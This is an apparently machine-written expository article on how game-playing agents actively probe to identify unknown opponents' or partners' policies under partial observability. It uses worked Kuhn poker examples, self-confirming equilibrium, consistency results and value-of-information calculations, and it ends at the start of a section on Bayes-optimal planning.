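# Active exploration to identify other agents' policies in partially observable games

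## Repeated games with unknown peers and a partial view

In a multiplayer game, the best way to play usually depends on how the others play. In poker, for example, bluffing works well against a player who folds too readily but loses money against one who calls every bet. An agent that meets unfamiliar players has to work out their habits before it can respond well, and early enough in the match to use what it learns. Artificial intelligence researchers call this problem peer adaptation, where a "peer" can be an opponent or a partner.

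Identifying a peer's policy is harder when the agent sees only part of the game. What it learns then depends partly on its own moves, and the most informative moves may lose it chips or take extra time. Active exploration means choosing informative moves on purpose.

Many of the examples come from poker. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) points out that a match against a human may last only two or three hundred hands, so a program that needs thousands of hands to find an opponent's weaknesses finds them too late. In the cooperative version of the problem, called ad hoc teamwork, an agent shares a goal with teammates it has never met and has had no chance to coordinate with beforehand. Bowling and McCracken introduced it in 2005, according to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which tests language models on the same skill. They studied robot soccer, where a pickup player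 joins an established team without knowing which plays the team is running or its own role in them. Sometimes the newcomer does not know the task either. The experiments in *RecBayes* (2025) treat an unknown team, an unknown task, and both at once as separate problems.

Robots that work beside people face a similar problem. A person mixing and pouring batter may be making pancakes or muffins, and a robot that only watches can remain unsure which for much of the task. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a shared kitchen and in a game of hide-and-seek where the robot often cannot see the person.

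### The setting in symbols

The usual formal model is the partially observable stochastic game, or POSG. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define it as a tuple ⟨I, S, b₀, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}⟩, where

- I is a finite set of agents;
- S is a set of states. A state contains everything true of the game at one moment, including what some players cannot see. In poker it includes every player's cards;
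- b₀ is a probability distribution over starting states, such as the one a shuffle produces;
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i;
- Oᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive;
- P gives the transition and observation probabilities: P(s′, o | s, a) is the probability that the joint action a (one action from each agent), taken in state s, leads to state s′ and yields the joint observation o;
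- Rᵢ is agent i's reward for each combination of state and joint action.

Whether two agents are partners or opponents depends entirely on their reward functions.

Peer adaptation singles out one of the agents, the ego agent. The others follow policies that the ego agent does not know. A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation an agent can find itself in. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, let the ego agent play N complete episodes with the same peers and ask it to maximise

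E [ Σₙ Σₜ rₙ,ₜ ],

where n runs over the N episodes, t over the steps of each episode, and rₙ,ₜ is the ego agent's reward at that step. N is the horizon. There is no free practice period in this sum: a chip lost in episode 3 to find something out weighs exactly as much as a chip lost through carelessness in episode 90. What the ego agent carries from one episode to the next is its context, the record of its own observations and actions. Nobody hands it the peer's private cards afterwards.

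*Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) gives the ego agent one episode to adapt to one of K equally likely fixed policies. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) draws the opponent's type from a known prior distribution and keeps it constant for the episode. The types are levels of reasoning. A level-0 opponent follows some baseline behaviour, and a level-k opponent plays a best response (the policy that earns most) to a player of level k − 1.

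All of this work assumes that the peer's policy is fixed. Southey and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic but adopt it because opponents that learn are difficult to model even in very small games.

### Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is the smallest game that shows the whole difficulty. In *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) chose it as close to a best case for opponent modelling because game theorists have solved it completely. They found that even in this game, a player could not learn to exploit an opponent fully within a short match.

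The deck contains a Jack, a Queen and a King, with the King highest. Each of two players antes one chip and receives one card. The third card stays face down. A player can bet one chip or pass. Player 1 acts first, and five betting sequences are possible.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 again | Result | Cards shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bets | bets (calls) | – | higher card wins 2 | yes |
| bets | passes (folds) | – | player 1 wins 1 | no |
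| passes | passes | – | higher card wins 1 | yes |
| passes | bets | bets (calls) | higher card wins 2 | yes |
| passes | bets | passes (folds) | player 2 wins 1 | no |

The players see each other's cards only at a showdown, when neither has folded.

Neither player should fold the King or call a bet with the Jack, and player 2 gains nothing by betting the Queen after a pass. Once these dominated moves are removed, player 2 chooses only the probability η of calling a bet with the Queen and the probability ξ of bluffing with the Jack after player 1 passes. A complete policy for player 2 is therefore a point (η, ξ) in a square. Player 1's policy has three numbers, which are the probabilities of betting the Jack, calling with the Queen after passing, and betting the King.

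In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing policy alone. Player 2 has exactly one equilibrium policy, η = ξ = 1/3, and player 1 has a family of them. If both play equilibrium policies, player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Player 1 can exploit any other policy of player 2, so it makes sense for the ego agent to play as player 1. The agent doesn't need to know η and ξ exactly. Hoehn and colleagues divide the square into six regions, each with a single deterministic best response for player 1, so the agent only needs to find the right region.

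### Belief, and what a folded card hides

Suppose the ego agent knows that its peer is one of two types. The cautious type calls a bet with the Queen 20% of the time, the stubborn type 80%, and they are otherwise identical. Before the first hand the ego agent considers them equally likely. This assignment of probabilities is its belief, and Bayes' rule revises it after each observation:

new belief in a type = (old belief × probability of the observation under that type) ÷ (the same product, summed over all types).

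If the cards are face up, the ego agent can see the peer's Queen. The ego agent bets, and the peer folds. A cautious peer folds here with probability 0.8 and a stubborn one with probability 0.2, so the belief that the peer is cautious rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Now suppose the peer's card is hidden. The ego agent holds the King, bets, and the peer folds. The ego agent knows neither the hidden state (which card the peer held) nor the hidden policy (what the peer does with each card). The peer had the Jack or the Queen with equal probability, and both types always fold the Jack. So a cautious peer folds with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.9, and a stubborn one with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.6. The belief in "cautious" rises only to 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6. It would take four such folds in a row to raise the belief above 80%, the level it reached after a single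 fold when the Queen was visible.

Southey and colleagues give the general form of this calculation. After a showdown, the likelihood of the hand under a candidate policy is proportional to the product of the probabilities that the policy assigns to the peer's moves, given the card the peer revealed. After a fold, the peer's card stays hidden, so the calculation sums that product over every card the peer might have held. Cards that all the candidate policies play alike, such as the Jack in the example, dilute the evidence from the rest. The ego agent's own action probabilities cancel out of the comparison because they are the same whichever type it faces. Its actions still matter because they help determine whether the hand reaches a showdown.

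Some folds reveal the peer's card. If the ego agent bets with the Jack and the peer folds, the peer must have held the Queen, because nobody folds the King. The belief then moves to 80%, as it would if the card had been shown. Hoehn and colleagues note that the tiny deck and the absence of dominated moves make such deductions possible in Kuhn poker. These deductions would fail against a peer that sometimes blundered.

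The gap between 60% and 80% is large enough to change what the ego agent should do next. Suppose it is dealt the Jack on the next hand, and only that hand's chips count. If it passes, it always loses its 1-chip ante, because a peer with the King bets and drives it out, and a peer with the Queen passes and wins the showdown. If it bluffs, it loses 2 chips when the peer has the King or calls with the Queen, and wins 1 when the peer folds the Queen. The bluff averages −0.8 against the cautious type and −1.7 against the stubborn one. If the agent puts 80% on the cautious type, bluffing is worth −0.98, slightly better than passing. At 60%, it is worth −1.16, which is clearly worse than passing.

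"Cautious" is the more likely type in both cases, and bluffing is the best response to it. An agent that played the best response to the most likely type would therefore bluff at 60% and lose by doing so. Kalanther and colleagues likewise point out that, in their setting, the best response to the most likely type may not bring the highest expected return while several types remain possible, even if the agent's belief is exactly right.

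A single distribution can represent both kinds of ignorance. Bernstein and colleagues define an agent's belief over pairs, each consisting of a game state and a plan for every other agent, which treats the others' plans as another hidden part of the world. In the repeated setting, knowing the peer's card helps for only one hand and is worth at most one pot, but the peer's policy lasts for all N episodes, so anything the ego agent learns about it early can earn rewards in every later episode.

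### From modelling opponents to exploring them

Modelling another player from its record goes back at least to fictitious play, a 1951 procedure in which each player treats the frequencies of the other's past moves as the other's strategy. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace the subject from there through chess, poker, dialogue systems and simulated soccer. Carmel and Markovitch (1996), in *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents*, represented the opponent in a repeated game as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states, and inferred the automaton from the opponent's replies. In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997), they combined this model learning with a strategy for exploring the opponent's behaviour. They tested it in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game without hidden information in which each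 player sees the other's move after every round.

In their survey, Albrecht and Stone listed exploration among nine open problems and remarked that it had received relatively little attention in almost twenty years. The available methods looked ahead to estimate what each action might reveal, and the computation needed for that search grows exponentially. The list also included learning a peer's policy under partial observability, where most existing work was confined to games such as poker. Albrecht and Stone assumed that the modelling agent has some way to tell which actions the others take.

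Papoudakis and colleagues reviewed the deep learning methods for modelling peers from the preceding years and found that nearly all still either gave the ego agent the peer's observations and actions during play or were tested in fully observable games. Their alternative, LIAM, uses the peer's data only in training, where a network learns to reconstruct what the peer saw and did from the ego agent's local record. During play, the ego agent has only that record. LIAM helps the agent learn more from whatever it happens to observe, but gives it no added reason to seek more informative observations.

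In 2024, Ma and colleagues argued that earlier work had overlooked exploration because it assumed that an ego agent could readily observe its peers. They recast peer adaptation as learning to create situations that reveal a peer's strategy. Their criticism seems fair to the deep-learning literature but less fair to poker research, where Hoehn and colleagues had tested a policy designed to force as many showdowns as possible nineteen years earlier. However, Hoehn and colleagues worked out that policy by hand for a three-card game, while agents trained with Ma and colleagues' method, PACE, must discover their own probes in games where nobody has specified in advance which moves are revealing.

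## Why passive observation can fail to identify a peer

An agent that observes passively plays the policy that currently looks best and updates its beliefs from what it happens to observe. This is often enough, but it fails when that policy never puts the peer in the situation the agent is wrong about, because the agent then never sees the evidence that would correct its error. Kuhn poker is small enough that the resulting loss in payoff can be calculated exactly.

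### Player 1's payoff in Kuhn poker

The ego agent is again player 1, and neither player makes a dominated move. Hoehn and colleagues call player 1's three probabilities α (betting the Jack), β (calling with the Queen after passing) and γ (betting the King). The peer's policy is still the pair (η, ξ), the probabilities of calling with the Queen and bluffing with the Jack. Player 1's average result in each of the six equally likely deals is as follows.

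| Player 1 holds | Player 2 holds | Player 1's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | α(1 − 3η) − (1 − α) |
| Jack | King | −2α − (1 − α) |
| Queen | Jack | ξ(3β − 1) + (1 − ξ) |
| Queen | King | −2β − (1 − β) |
| King | Jack | γ + (1 − γ)(1 + ξ) |
| King | Queen | γ(1 + η) + (1 − γ) |

Take the Jack against the Queen. If player 1 bets, it loses 2 chips when the peer calls and wins 1 when the peer folds, an average of −2η + (1 − η) = 1 − 3η. If it passes, the peer passes too and wins the showdown, which costs player 1 its ante. The other rows follow in the same way. Adding the six results and dividing by six gives

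payoff per hand = [α(1 − 3η) + β(3ξ − 1) + γ(η − ξ) − ξ] / 6.

Each of player 1's probabilities multiplies one bracket, so the best response sets that probability to 1 when the bracket is positive and to 0 when it is negative. Player 1 should bluff with the Jack if the peer calls with the Queen less than a third of the time, and call with the Queen if the peer bluffs more than a third of the time. It should bet the King only if the peer calls with the Queen more often than it bluffs with the Jack; otherwise player 1 earns more by passing and letting the peer bluff. These comparisons produce the six regions of the (η, ξ) square. At the peer's equilibrium policy every bracket is zero, so player 1 does equally well whatever it chooses.

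### The greedy trap

Suppose the peer bluffs with the Jack 80% of the time (ξ = 0.8) and calls with the Queen only 10% of the time (η = 0.1). The ego agent already knows ξ, but it has never seen the peer face a bet with the Queen, so its belief about η is still the prior. Hoehn and colleagues use a uniform prior by default, which has a mean of 0.5.

A greedy agent plays the best response to its current belief without considering later hands. The payoff is linear in η, so this choice depends only on the mean of the belief, not on how uncertain the agent is. At η = 0.5, the bracketed terms are −0.5 for α, 1.4 for β and −0.3 for γ, so the greedy agent never bets and always calls with the Queen (α = 0, β = 1, γ = 0).

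The peer uses η only when it faces a bet. An ego agent that never bets never sees that decision, so its belief about η stays at 0.5 and it makes the same choice in every later hand. It earns (1.4 − 0.8)/6 = 0.100 chips a hand. The best response to the real peer also bluffs with the Jack, and earns (0.7 + 1.4 − 0.8)/6 = 0.217 chips a hand. Over 200 hands, the agent that never bets earns about 20 chips, while the best response earns about 43.

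The ego agent sees no evidence that its model is wrong. The model still predicts the right winnings, exactly 0.100 a hand, because η drops out of the formula when α and γ are both zero. The ego agent also learns the peer's card in every hand but nothing about η, so hidden cards don't cause the problem. Under this policy, almost every hand ends in a showdown, which reveals the card. The exception is when the ego agent holds the Jack and folds to a bet. It can then deduce that the peer has the King, because the peer never bets the Queen.

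Two observed folds by a Queen would be enough to make a greedy ego agent bluff with the Jack, because they would lower the mean of its belief to 1/4. While the mean is 0.5, however, a bluff looks a quarter of a chip worse than passing, so the agent passes every time it holds the Jack.

Playing a safe equilibrium policy while learning doesn't necessarily help. Player 1's equilibrium policies have the form α = γ/3, β = (1 + γ)/3, with γ anywhere from 0 to 1, and the one with γ = 0 never bets. Hoehn and colleagues found that player 1 learned faster when using equilibrium policies with a high γ.

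A wrong belief about η doesn't always lower the ego agent's payoff. If the peer called with the Queen 60% of the time, the ego agent would know just as little about η, but never betting would be the right reply. A wrong belief lowers the payoff only when the true η lies in a different region of the square from the η the agent believes.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

Economists have studied the same problem by asking what learning converges to. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens on the path of play. Beliefs about situations that play never reaches can be false, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires those to be correct too.

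In Kuhn poker, the greedy agent satisfies both conditions of the definition, but the peer does not, because it follows a fixed policy and isn't responding to anything.

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) calls a false belief of this kind a "superstition". If a superstition makes a bad action look good, the player tries the action and discovers the error, but if it makes a good action look bad, the player never tests it. In one of the paper's examples, a government taxes heavily because it believes that lower taxes would not increase investment. It receives a payoff of 1.5 and expects 1 from lowering taxes, but would in fact get 2.

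Occasional deviations don't always solve the problem. In another of their examples, an international agency decides whether countries should offer monopolies to a foreign investor. Sometimes one country refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other. In the agency's data, a country without monopolies therefore gets no investment and produces no welfare, compared with an average of 3.3 for a country that grants them. If both countries refused at once, the investor would stay and each would produce 4. Although the single refusals are real experiments, they wrongly suggest that both countries should offer monopolies. An agent facing two peers could make the same mistake by varying one part of its policy at a time.

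Human players seem to have this problem too. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Fudenberg and Levine distinguish between losses that players could recognise from the play they saw and losses that only experimenting would have revealed. Proposers' unrecognised losses were three to five times as large as the losses responders knowingly took by rejecting ungenerous offers. But proposers usually get only about ten rounds, and it takes several to estimate how often people reject a given offer, so many of them may have been right not to experiment.

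A player in a self-confirming equilibrium can be wrong about the peer's policy even when the outcome matches that of a Nash equilibrium. The outcomes do match in two-player games where both players know the odds of the deal and each holds a single consistent belief. But this only means that some behaviour off the path would justify the outcome, not that the actual peer behaves that way. In the Kuhn poker example, never betting would be justified against a peer who called with the Queen half the time, but the actual peer calls with it a tenth of the time.

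A player who cares enough about future rounds will experiment, and Fudenberg and Levine report that very patient players correct false beliefs about play one step off the path. False beliefs about play two or more steps off can persist, because the player reaches those situations so rarely that knowing about them is worth little. A single bet tests the belief about η, so that belief is one step off the path. Longer games have many decisions further off the path.

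The original definition assumes that players see how each game ended, but in poker a fold hides part of the ending. *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Kamada, 2015) extends the idea to players who can only tell which group of possible endings occurred. Their beliefs then only have to match how often each group occurs, which leaves more room for error. The extension also lets a player reason about what the others must have learned. In one example, a player who always stays out of a game cannot see how the other two play it. She can still infer that they have settled into equilibrium, but only if they keep playing each other in her absence. This kind of inference assumes that peers are rational, so it is of little use against a peer whose mistakes the agent hopes to exploit.

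### What identification requires

A peer's policy is identifiable if different policies would produce different observations given how the ego agent plays. For example, an ego agent that never bets can't distinguish any two peers with the same ξ, but one that bluffs with the Jack can.

Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, turns this into a theorem about long matches. Call a modelling method consistent if its model converges to the peer's true fixed policy as the number of hands grows without limit. Let y stand for the peer's policy and y* for the true one. Let s be one of the ego agent's deterministic strategies, and P_s(y) the distribution of what the ego agent observes when it plays s against y. Ganzfried assumes that there is a set S₀ of the ego agent's strategies such that

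- no two peer policies give the same distributions P_s for every s in S₀, so the strategies in S₀ jointly identify the peer;
- the ego agent plays each strategy in S₀ in a positive fraction of hands, and that fraction does not shrink to zero over time.

Then the ego agent's belief concentrates on y*, and its most probable model converges to y*. The ego agent may choose its strategies based on what it has seen.

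The proof measures how quickly evidence builds up against a false candidate y. Per hand, the average advantage of the truth in log-likelihood approaches

Σ_s w_s · D(P_s(y*) ‖ P_s(y)),

where w_s is the fraction of hands in which the ego agent plays s. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the conditions hold, at least one term is positive for every false candidate, so the evidence against it grows without limit. In the greedy trap all the weight is on one strategy, and under that strategy η = 0.1 and η = 0.5 give identical observations. The sum is zero, and a million hands contain no more evidence about η than one.

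In the Kuhn example, the ego agent could meet both conditions by playing α = 1, β = 1, γ = 0 in one hand out of every hundred, forever. Ganzfried warns that playing a best response to the current model does not by itself guarantee that the agent will collect the information it needs, and that reaching every situation in which the peer has a decision to make isn't enough either. For example, if the peer is equally likely to hold either of two cards and the ego agent never finds out which, a peer that always raises with the first card and never with the second looks the same as one that always raises with the second and never with the first.

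The theorem gives sufficient conditions for identification, and its guarantee holds only in the limit. It doesn't establish how many hands identification takes, or whether the benefit of the knowledge exceeds the losses from acquiring it by the time the match ends.

### When the right model is not among the candidates

A learner can also settle on a wrong model even when it sees everything. Ganzfried's example is Bayesian Best Response, a method from Southey and colleagues' work on poker. An exact posterior over all possible policies is hard to compute in a large game, so the practical version draws a small number of candidate policies from the prior before the match. It then tracks the probability of each candidate and plays a best response to their probability-weighted average.

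Ganzfried uses rock-paper-scissors to show two ways this can go wrong. In one, the peer plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the candidates are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). No weighted average of the candidates plays rock more than half the time, so the model can't learn the peer's actual strategy however long the match lasts.

The method can fail even when the peer's policy is an average of the candidates. Suppose the peer plays each of three moves a third of the time, and the candidates are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Their equal average is exactly the peer's policy, so a model that gives them equal weight starts with the right prediction. But Bayes' rule treats the candidates as rival explanations, and the weight shifts toward the single one that fits best. If the three moves turn up equally often, each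 candidate's weight after t rounds is proportional to the product of its three probabilities, raised to the power t/3. The products are 0.032, 0.018 and 0.030. The first candidate has about 65% of the weight after 30 rounds and 99.8% after 300, so the model's prediction moves away from the peer's policy as data come in.

These examples prove the point about consistency, but neither shows a lasting loss. Against the peer that plays rock 80% of the time, the method settles on the candidate that plays rock half the time. Paper is the best response to both. Against a peer that plays all three moves equally, every response earns zero on average. As in Kuhn poker, a wrong model lowers the payoff only if it leads to a different response.

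The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Bayesian Best Response needs more or better candidate policies. Probing would not help it in rock-paper-scissors, because it already sees every throw the peer makes. The greedy Kuhn player has the true policy among its candidates but lacks the observations to identify it.

### Where greedy learning does well

Ganzfried's own algorithm, FMAP, does away with the sample and searches the whole space of peer policies for the most probable one. It maximises

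Σ_r (c_r − 1) log y_r + Σ_t log ( Σ_{r ∈ o(t)} q_r y_r ).

Here y_r is the probability that the peer's policy assigns to a sequence of its own moves r, such as folding the Queen to a bet, and c_r sets the strength of the prior. The set o(t) contains every course of play compatible with what the ego agent saw in hand t, and q_r weights each one by the probability of the deal. Folded cards therefore enter the sum much as they do in Southey and colleagues' calculation. The function is concave if every c_r is at least 1, so a hill-climbing optimiser can't get stuck at a lower local maximum.

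FMAP then plays a best response to this most probable policy. A best response to the posterior mean would maximise expected payoff in the current hand, but the mean is harder to compute. Either way, the algorithm is greedy and does no deliberate probing.

Ganzfried tested it as player 1 in Kuhn poker against 100 randomly generated peers, for 3,000 hands each. Each sampling method used ten candidates. Thompson's Response draws one candidate at random according to the current probabilities and responds to it, while Max a Posteriori Response responds to the most probable one. The average expected payoffs at the last hand, in chips per hand, were as follows.

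| Method | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Best response to the true policy | 0.576 |
| FMAP | 0.573 |
| Bayesian Best Response | 0.557 |
| Thompson's Response | 0.547 |
| Max a Posteriori Response | 0.537 |
| Best equilibrium policy for each peer | 0.173 |

FMAP overtook the sampling methods within the first hundred hands and finished within 0.003 of the maximum, so it can't have lost much to traps. At most about three of the 100 peers can have cost it as much as the 0.117 chips a hand that the greedy player loses in the example above.

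The choice of peers probably explains this result. The consistency theorem doesn't, because a greedy learner isn't guaranteed to meet its conditions. Ganzfried's peers can make any move, including dominated ones, and under the prior, each move has probability one half on average. A peer is therefore as likely to fold the King to a bet as to call with it. Against such a peer, bluffing with the Jack loses half a chip on average and passing loses a whole one, so the greedy learner bluffs from the first hand and immediately starts to see how the peer responds. The ego agent in the trap correctly assumed that its peer would never fold the King, which made the bluff look unprofitable. Greedy play explores well when the agent expects its peers to blunder, but it may stop exploring when the agent has reason to think they are competent.

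### Passive methods with neural networks

In larger games an agent can't list the possible policies of its peer, so it learns a summary of the peer's behaviour instead. LIAM, the method of Papoudakis and colleagues, is the standard passive way to do this. It has three parts:

1. An encoder, which is a recurrent network, reads the ego agent's own observations and actions so far and compresses them into a vector z.
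2. A decoder takes z and tries to reconstruct what the peer is observing and doing at that step. Its training loss is the squared error of the reconstructed observation minus the log-probability it gave to the peer's actual action. The designers discard the decoder after training.
3. The ego agent's policy receives z along with its current observation, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to maximise reward. The reward signal does not alter the encoder.

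Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in three games, each with ten fixed peer policies. In every game, LIAM's returns were closer to those of an agent that could always see the peer's observations and actions than to those of an agent with no peer model.

In one of the games, two agents must each walk to the landmark of their own colour, but each sees only the other's colour, so they have to tell each other by message. After ten steps, LIAM correctly predicted both the peer's action and its own colour more than 90% of the time. Its predictions were less accurate in a foraging game and a chase game, where the ego agent often couldn't see the others.

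The messaging game also shows that a passive method can benefit from something close to probing. In one recorded episode, the ego agent first believed it was blue, sent several different messages, watched how the peer responded, and then correctly changed its belief to red. When Papoudakis and colleagues removed the ego agent's own actions from the encoder's input, returns fell significantly, because LIAM could no longer connect the peer's behaviour with the messages that had prompted it. The ego agent had to send messages anyway to help its partner, so it gained this information without sacrificing reward, whereas in Kuhn poker the informative bet looks like a losing one.

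Papoudakis and colleagues state that the peer's actions must affect what the ego agent observes. Otherwise, LIAM can only learn an average over everything the peer might be doing. The Kuhn example suggests a further limit, because the decoder's loss counts only the moves a peer makes. A decoder trained on hands without bets could predict the peer's moves in those hands as accurately as possible and still have learned nothing about how the peer responds to a bet.

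### Foraging in fog

In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) found a game in which passive inference helps considerably, and looked for the point at which it stops helping. Two agents compete for food on an 11 × 11 grid and can see only two or five cells around them. A model takes the ego agent's recent observations and produces a map of where the opponent is probably heading. To train this model, Petran and Edelkamp label each recorded game with the food the opponent actually reached. A second network, which chooses the ego agent's moves, receives the map as an extra input.

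Equally good players would collect equal shares of the food. On a map with scattered food, using the more stable of two training set-ups, the agent with the opponent model collected 95% of an equal share in thick fog and 99.9% in thin fog. Without the model, the same agent collected between 77% and 88%.

Part of the benefit came from steadier training rather than from reading the opponent during play. Petran and Edelkamp separated the two effects by blanking out the map after training. On the scattered map in thick fog, the agent's score against the opponent it had trained with fell from 3.33 items of food to 2.23, below the score of the agent that never had a model. In the less stable set-up, some of the advantage remained after the blanking.

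Inference gave almost no advantage in two situations. On a map with densely packed food, losing one item hardly mattered because another was close by. There was also little to infer about an opponent that followed the ego agent around to deny it food, since the opponent's target was the ego agent.

The study is small, with three training runs per configuration and only scripted opponents, and blanking an input may disrupt a network in ways other than removing information. The result still makes sense, because the unknown is the opponent's current goal, which it acts on at every step. A forager reveals its destination by walking towards it, whatever the ego agent does. A tendency that the opponent shows only when challenged would be much harder to detect by passive observation.

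### When ordinary play reveals enough

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact condition for when greedy learning works in the long run. In its setting, an agent repeatedly chooses a policy, receives a reward and may also observe something else. The agent knows a finite set of models that includes the true one, and it always plays the optimal policy for the model that currently fits best.

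A greedy agent can get stuck on a suboptimal policy if its set of models contains a decoy. A decoy is a false model whose optimal policy is not optimal in reality, but which predicts exactly the rewards and observations that this policy produces. The agent may with some probability play the decoy's policy forever, in which case its total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This can happen even if the agent starts with some data on every policy. Without a decoy, the shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

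In the Kuhn example, the model η = 0.5, ξ = 0.8 is a decoy for the real peer. A little early data would reduce the danger but not remove it. Suppose the ego agent had seen the peer make two decisions with the Queen before the match began. If at least one was a call, which has a 19% chance of happening, the mean of the ego agent's belief would be 1/2 or 3/4, both below 0.8, and it would never bet again.

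The payoff formula shows which Kuhn peers have decoys. The ego agent always passes with the Queen, so it sees how often the peer bets after a pass, which always reveals ξ, the peer's rate of bluffing with the Jack. It fails to learn η only if it never bets, and never betting is a best response only when η lies between 1/3 and ξ. A peer that bluffs less than a third of the time therefore has no decoy, and greedy play will find the right reply. A peer that bluffs more often has a decoy if η is below 1/3 or above ξ. Peers with decoys cover four ninths of the (ξ, η) square.

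Passive observation can be enough to identify a peer if the peer's habits are correlated. Suppose the ego agent knows that every peer in the pool either rarely calls (η = 0.1) and often bluffs (ξ = 0.8), or often calls (η = 0.5) and rarely bluffs (ξ = 0.2). It can then infer η from how often the peer bluffs, without ever making a bet. This inference can fail for a peer from outside the pool, which may combine the habits differently.

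Variety in the situations an agent meets can also substitute for exploration. *Exploration-Free Contextual Bandits* (2017) shows that a greedy algorithm can match the long-run guarantees of algorithms that explore, if its situations vary randomly enough. Shuffling cards provides some of this variety. In a game with many possible hands, the agent will sometimes hold one strong enough to bet against any plausible peer, and it then sees how the peer responds. Kuhn poker has too few cards for this to happen reliably, and the trapped player passes with all three. Slivkins and colleagues find that variety seems to help only when the problem also has enough structure for the agent to apply what it learns in one situation to others.

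All of these conditions concern infinitely long matches. The constant factor in the logarithmic bound can be very large when the models are hard to tell apart, so an agent that would eventually identify its peer through ordinary play may still not do so within 200 hands.

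## What a probe is worth when the number of episodes is fixed

A probe lowers reward now but may raise it in every later episode, so its value depends on how many episodes remain. In Kuhn poker, one can calculate how long a match must be for later gains to make up for a losing bluff.

### The price of one bluff

In this example, the peer again bluffs with the Jack 80% of the time (ξ = 0.8), and the ego agent knows this. The ego agent also knows that the peer calls a bet with the Queen either 10% or 90% of the time (η = 0.1 or 0.9), and considers the two equally likely. The mean of its belief about η is 0.5, so the greedy reply is still never to bet, which earns 0.100 chips a hand.

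The value of information is the expected rise in future reward from knowing more about the peer before acting. Let V(b) be the most the agent can expect to earn per hand by acting on belief b, and let b_o be its belief after observation o. An observation is then worth

Σ_o P(o | b) · V(b_o) − V(b)

for each hand that follows. By the agent's own reckoning this can't be negative, because the agent could always ignore what it saw. It is zero if the old policy would still be best after every possible observation.

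An agent that knew η would earn 0.217 a hand against the peer that rarely calls. It would earn 0.117 against the peer that usually calls, by betting the King and winning when the peer calls with the Queen. The average is 0.167, so knowing η adds 0.067 a hand.

A single observation is worth less. If the ego agent bluffs with the Jack and the peer folds the Queen, the agent's probability that η = 0.1 rises to 90% and its mean estimate of η falls to 0.18. Its best response is then to bluff with every Jack, which earns 0.177 a hand. If the peer calls, the mean rises to 0.82, just high enough to make betting the King worthwhile, and the agent earns 0.103. The two outcomes are equally likely, so expected earnings are 0.140 a hand, a rise of 0.040, and each further observation adds less than the one before.

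| Decisions with the Queen observed | Expected earnings per hand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.140 |
| 2 | 0.152 |
| 3 | 0.159 |
| η known exactly | 0.167 |

Bluffing with every Jack costs (3 × 0.5 − 1)/6 = 0.083 chips a hand at the current belief. The bluff is informative only when the peer holds the Queen, which happens in one deal out of six, so the agent waits six hands on average and loses about half a chip to get its first answer. Earning that back at 0.040 chips a hand takes another 12.5 hands. If we ignore anything the agent learns later, probing is worthwhile only in a match of about 19 hands or more. In a 200-hand match, probing raises expected winnings from 20 chips to about 27.

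That calculation assumes that the agent commits before the first deal. It can do slightly better by deciding after it sees its card. If it holds the Jack, bluffing costs a quarter of a chip on average and the peer has an even chance of holding the Queen, so the bluff is worthwhile if at least 13 hands remain. Including what the agent could learn in later hands lowers this only to about 12. That later learning costs no chips, because an agent playing the best response bluffs with the Jack anyway after seeing a fold, and bets the King after seeing a call. Either way, the peer will face more bets while holding the Queen.

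### Planning over beliefs

The calculation above stops after one observation. A complete solution also accounts for what the agent will do with each later one. Let W_n(b) be the most the agent can expect to earn in total over n remaining episodes, starting from belief b. Then W₀ = 0 and

W_n(b) = max_a [ r(a, b) + Σ_o P(o | a, b) · W_{n−1}(b_{a,o}) ],

where a is the agent's policy for the next episode, r(a, b) is the reward it expects from that episode, and b_{a,o} is its belief after playing a and observing o. The policy that solves this recursion is called Bayes-optimal. It contains no special rule for exploring. The agent gives up reward in the first term exactly when the second term rises by more, and in the last episode it always plays greedily because there is nothing left to learn for.

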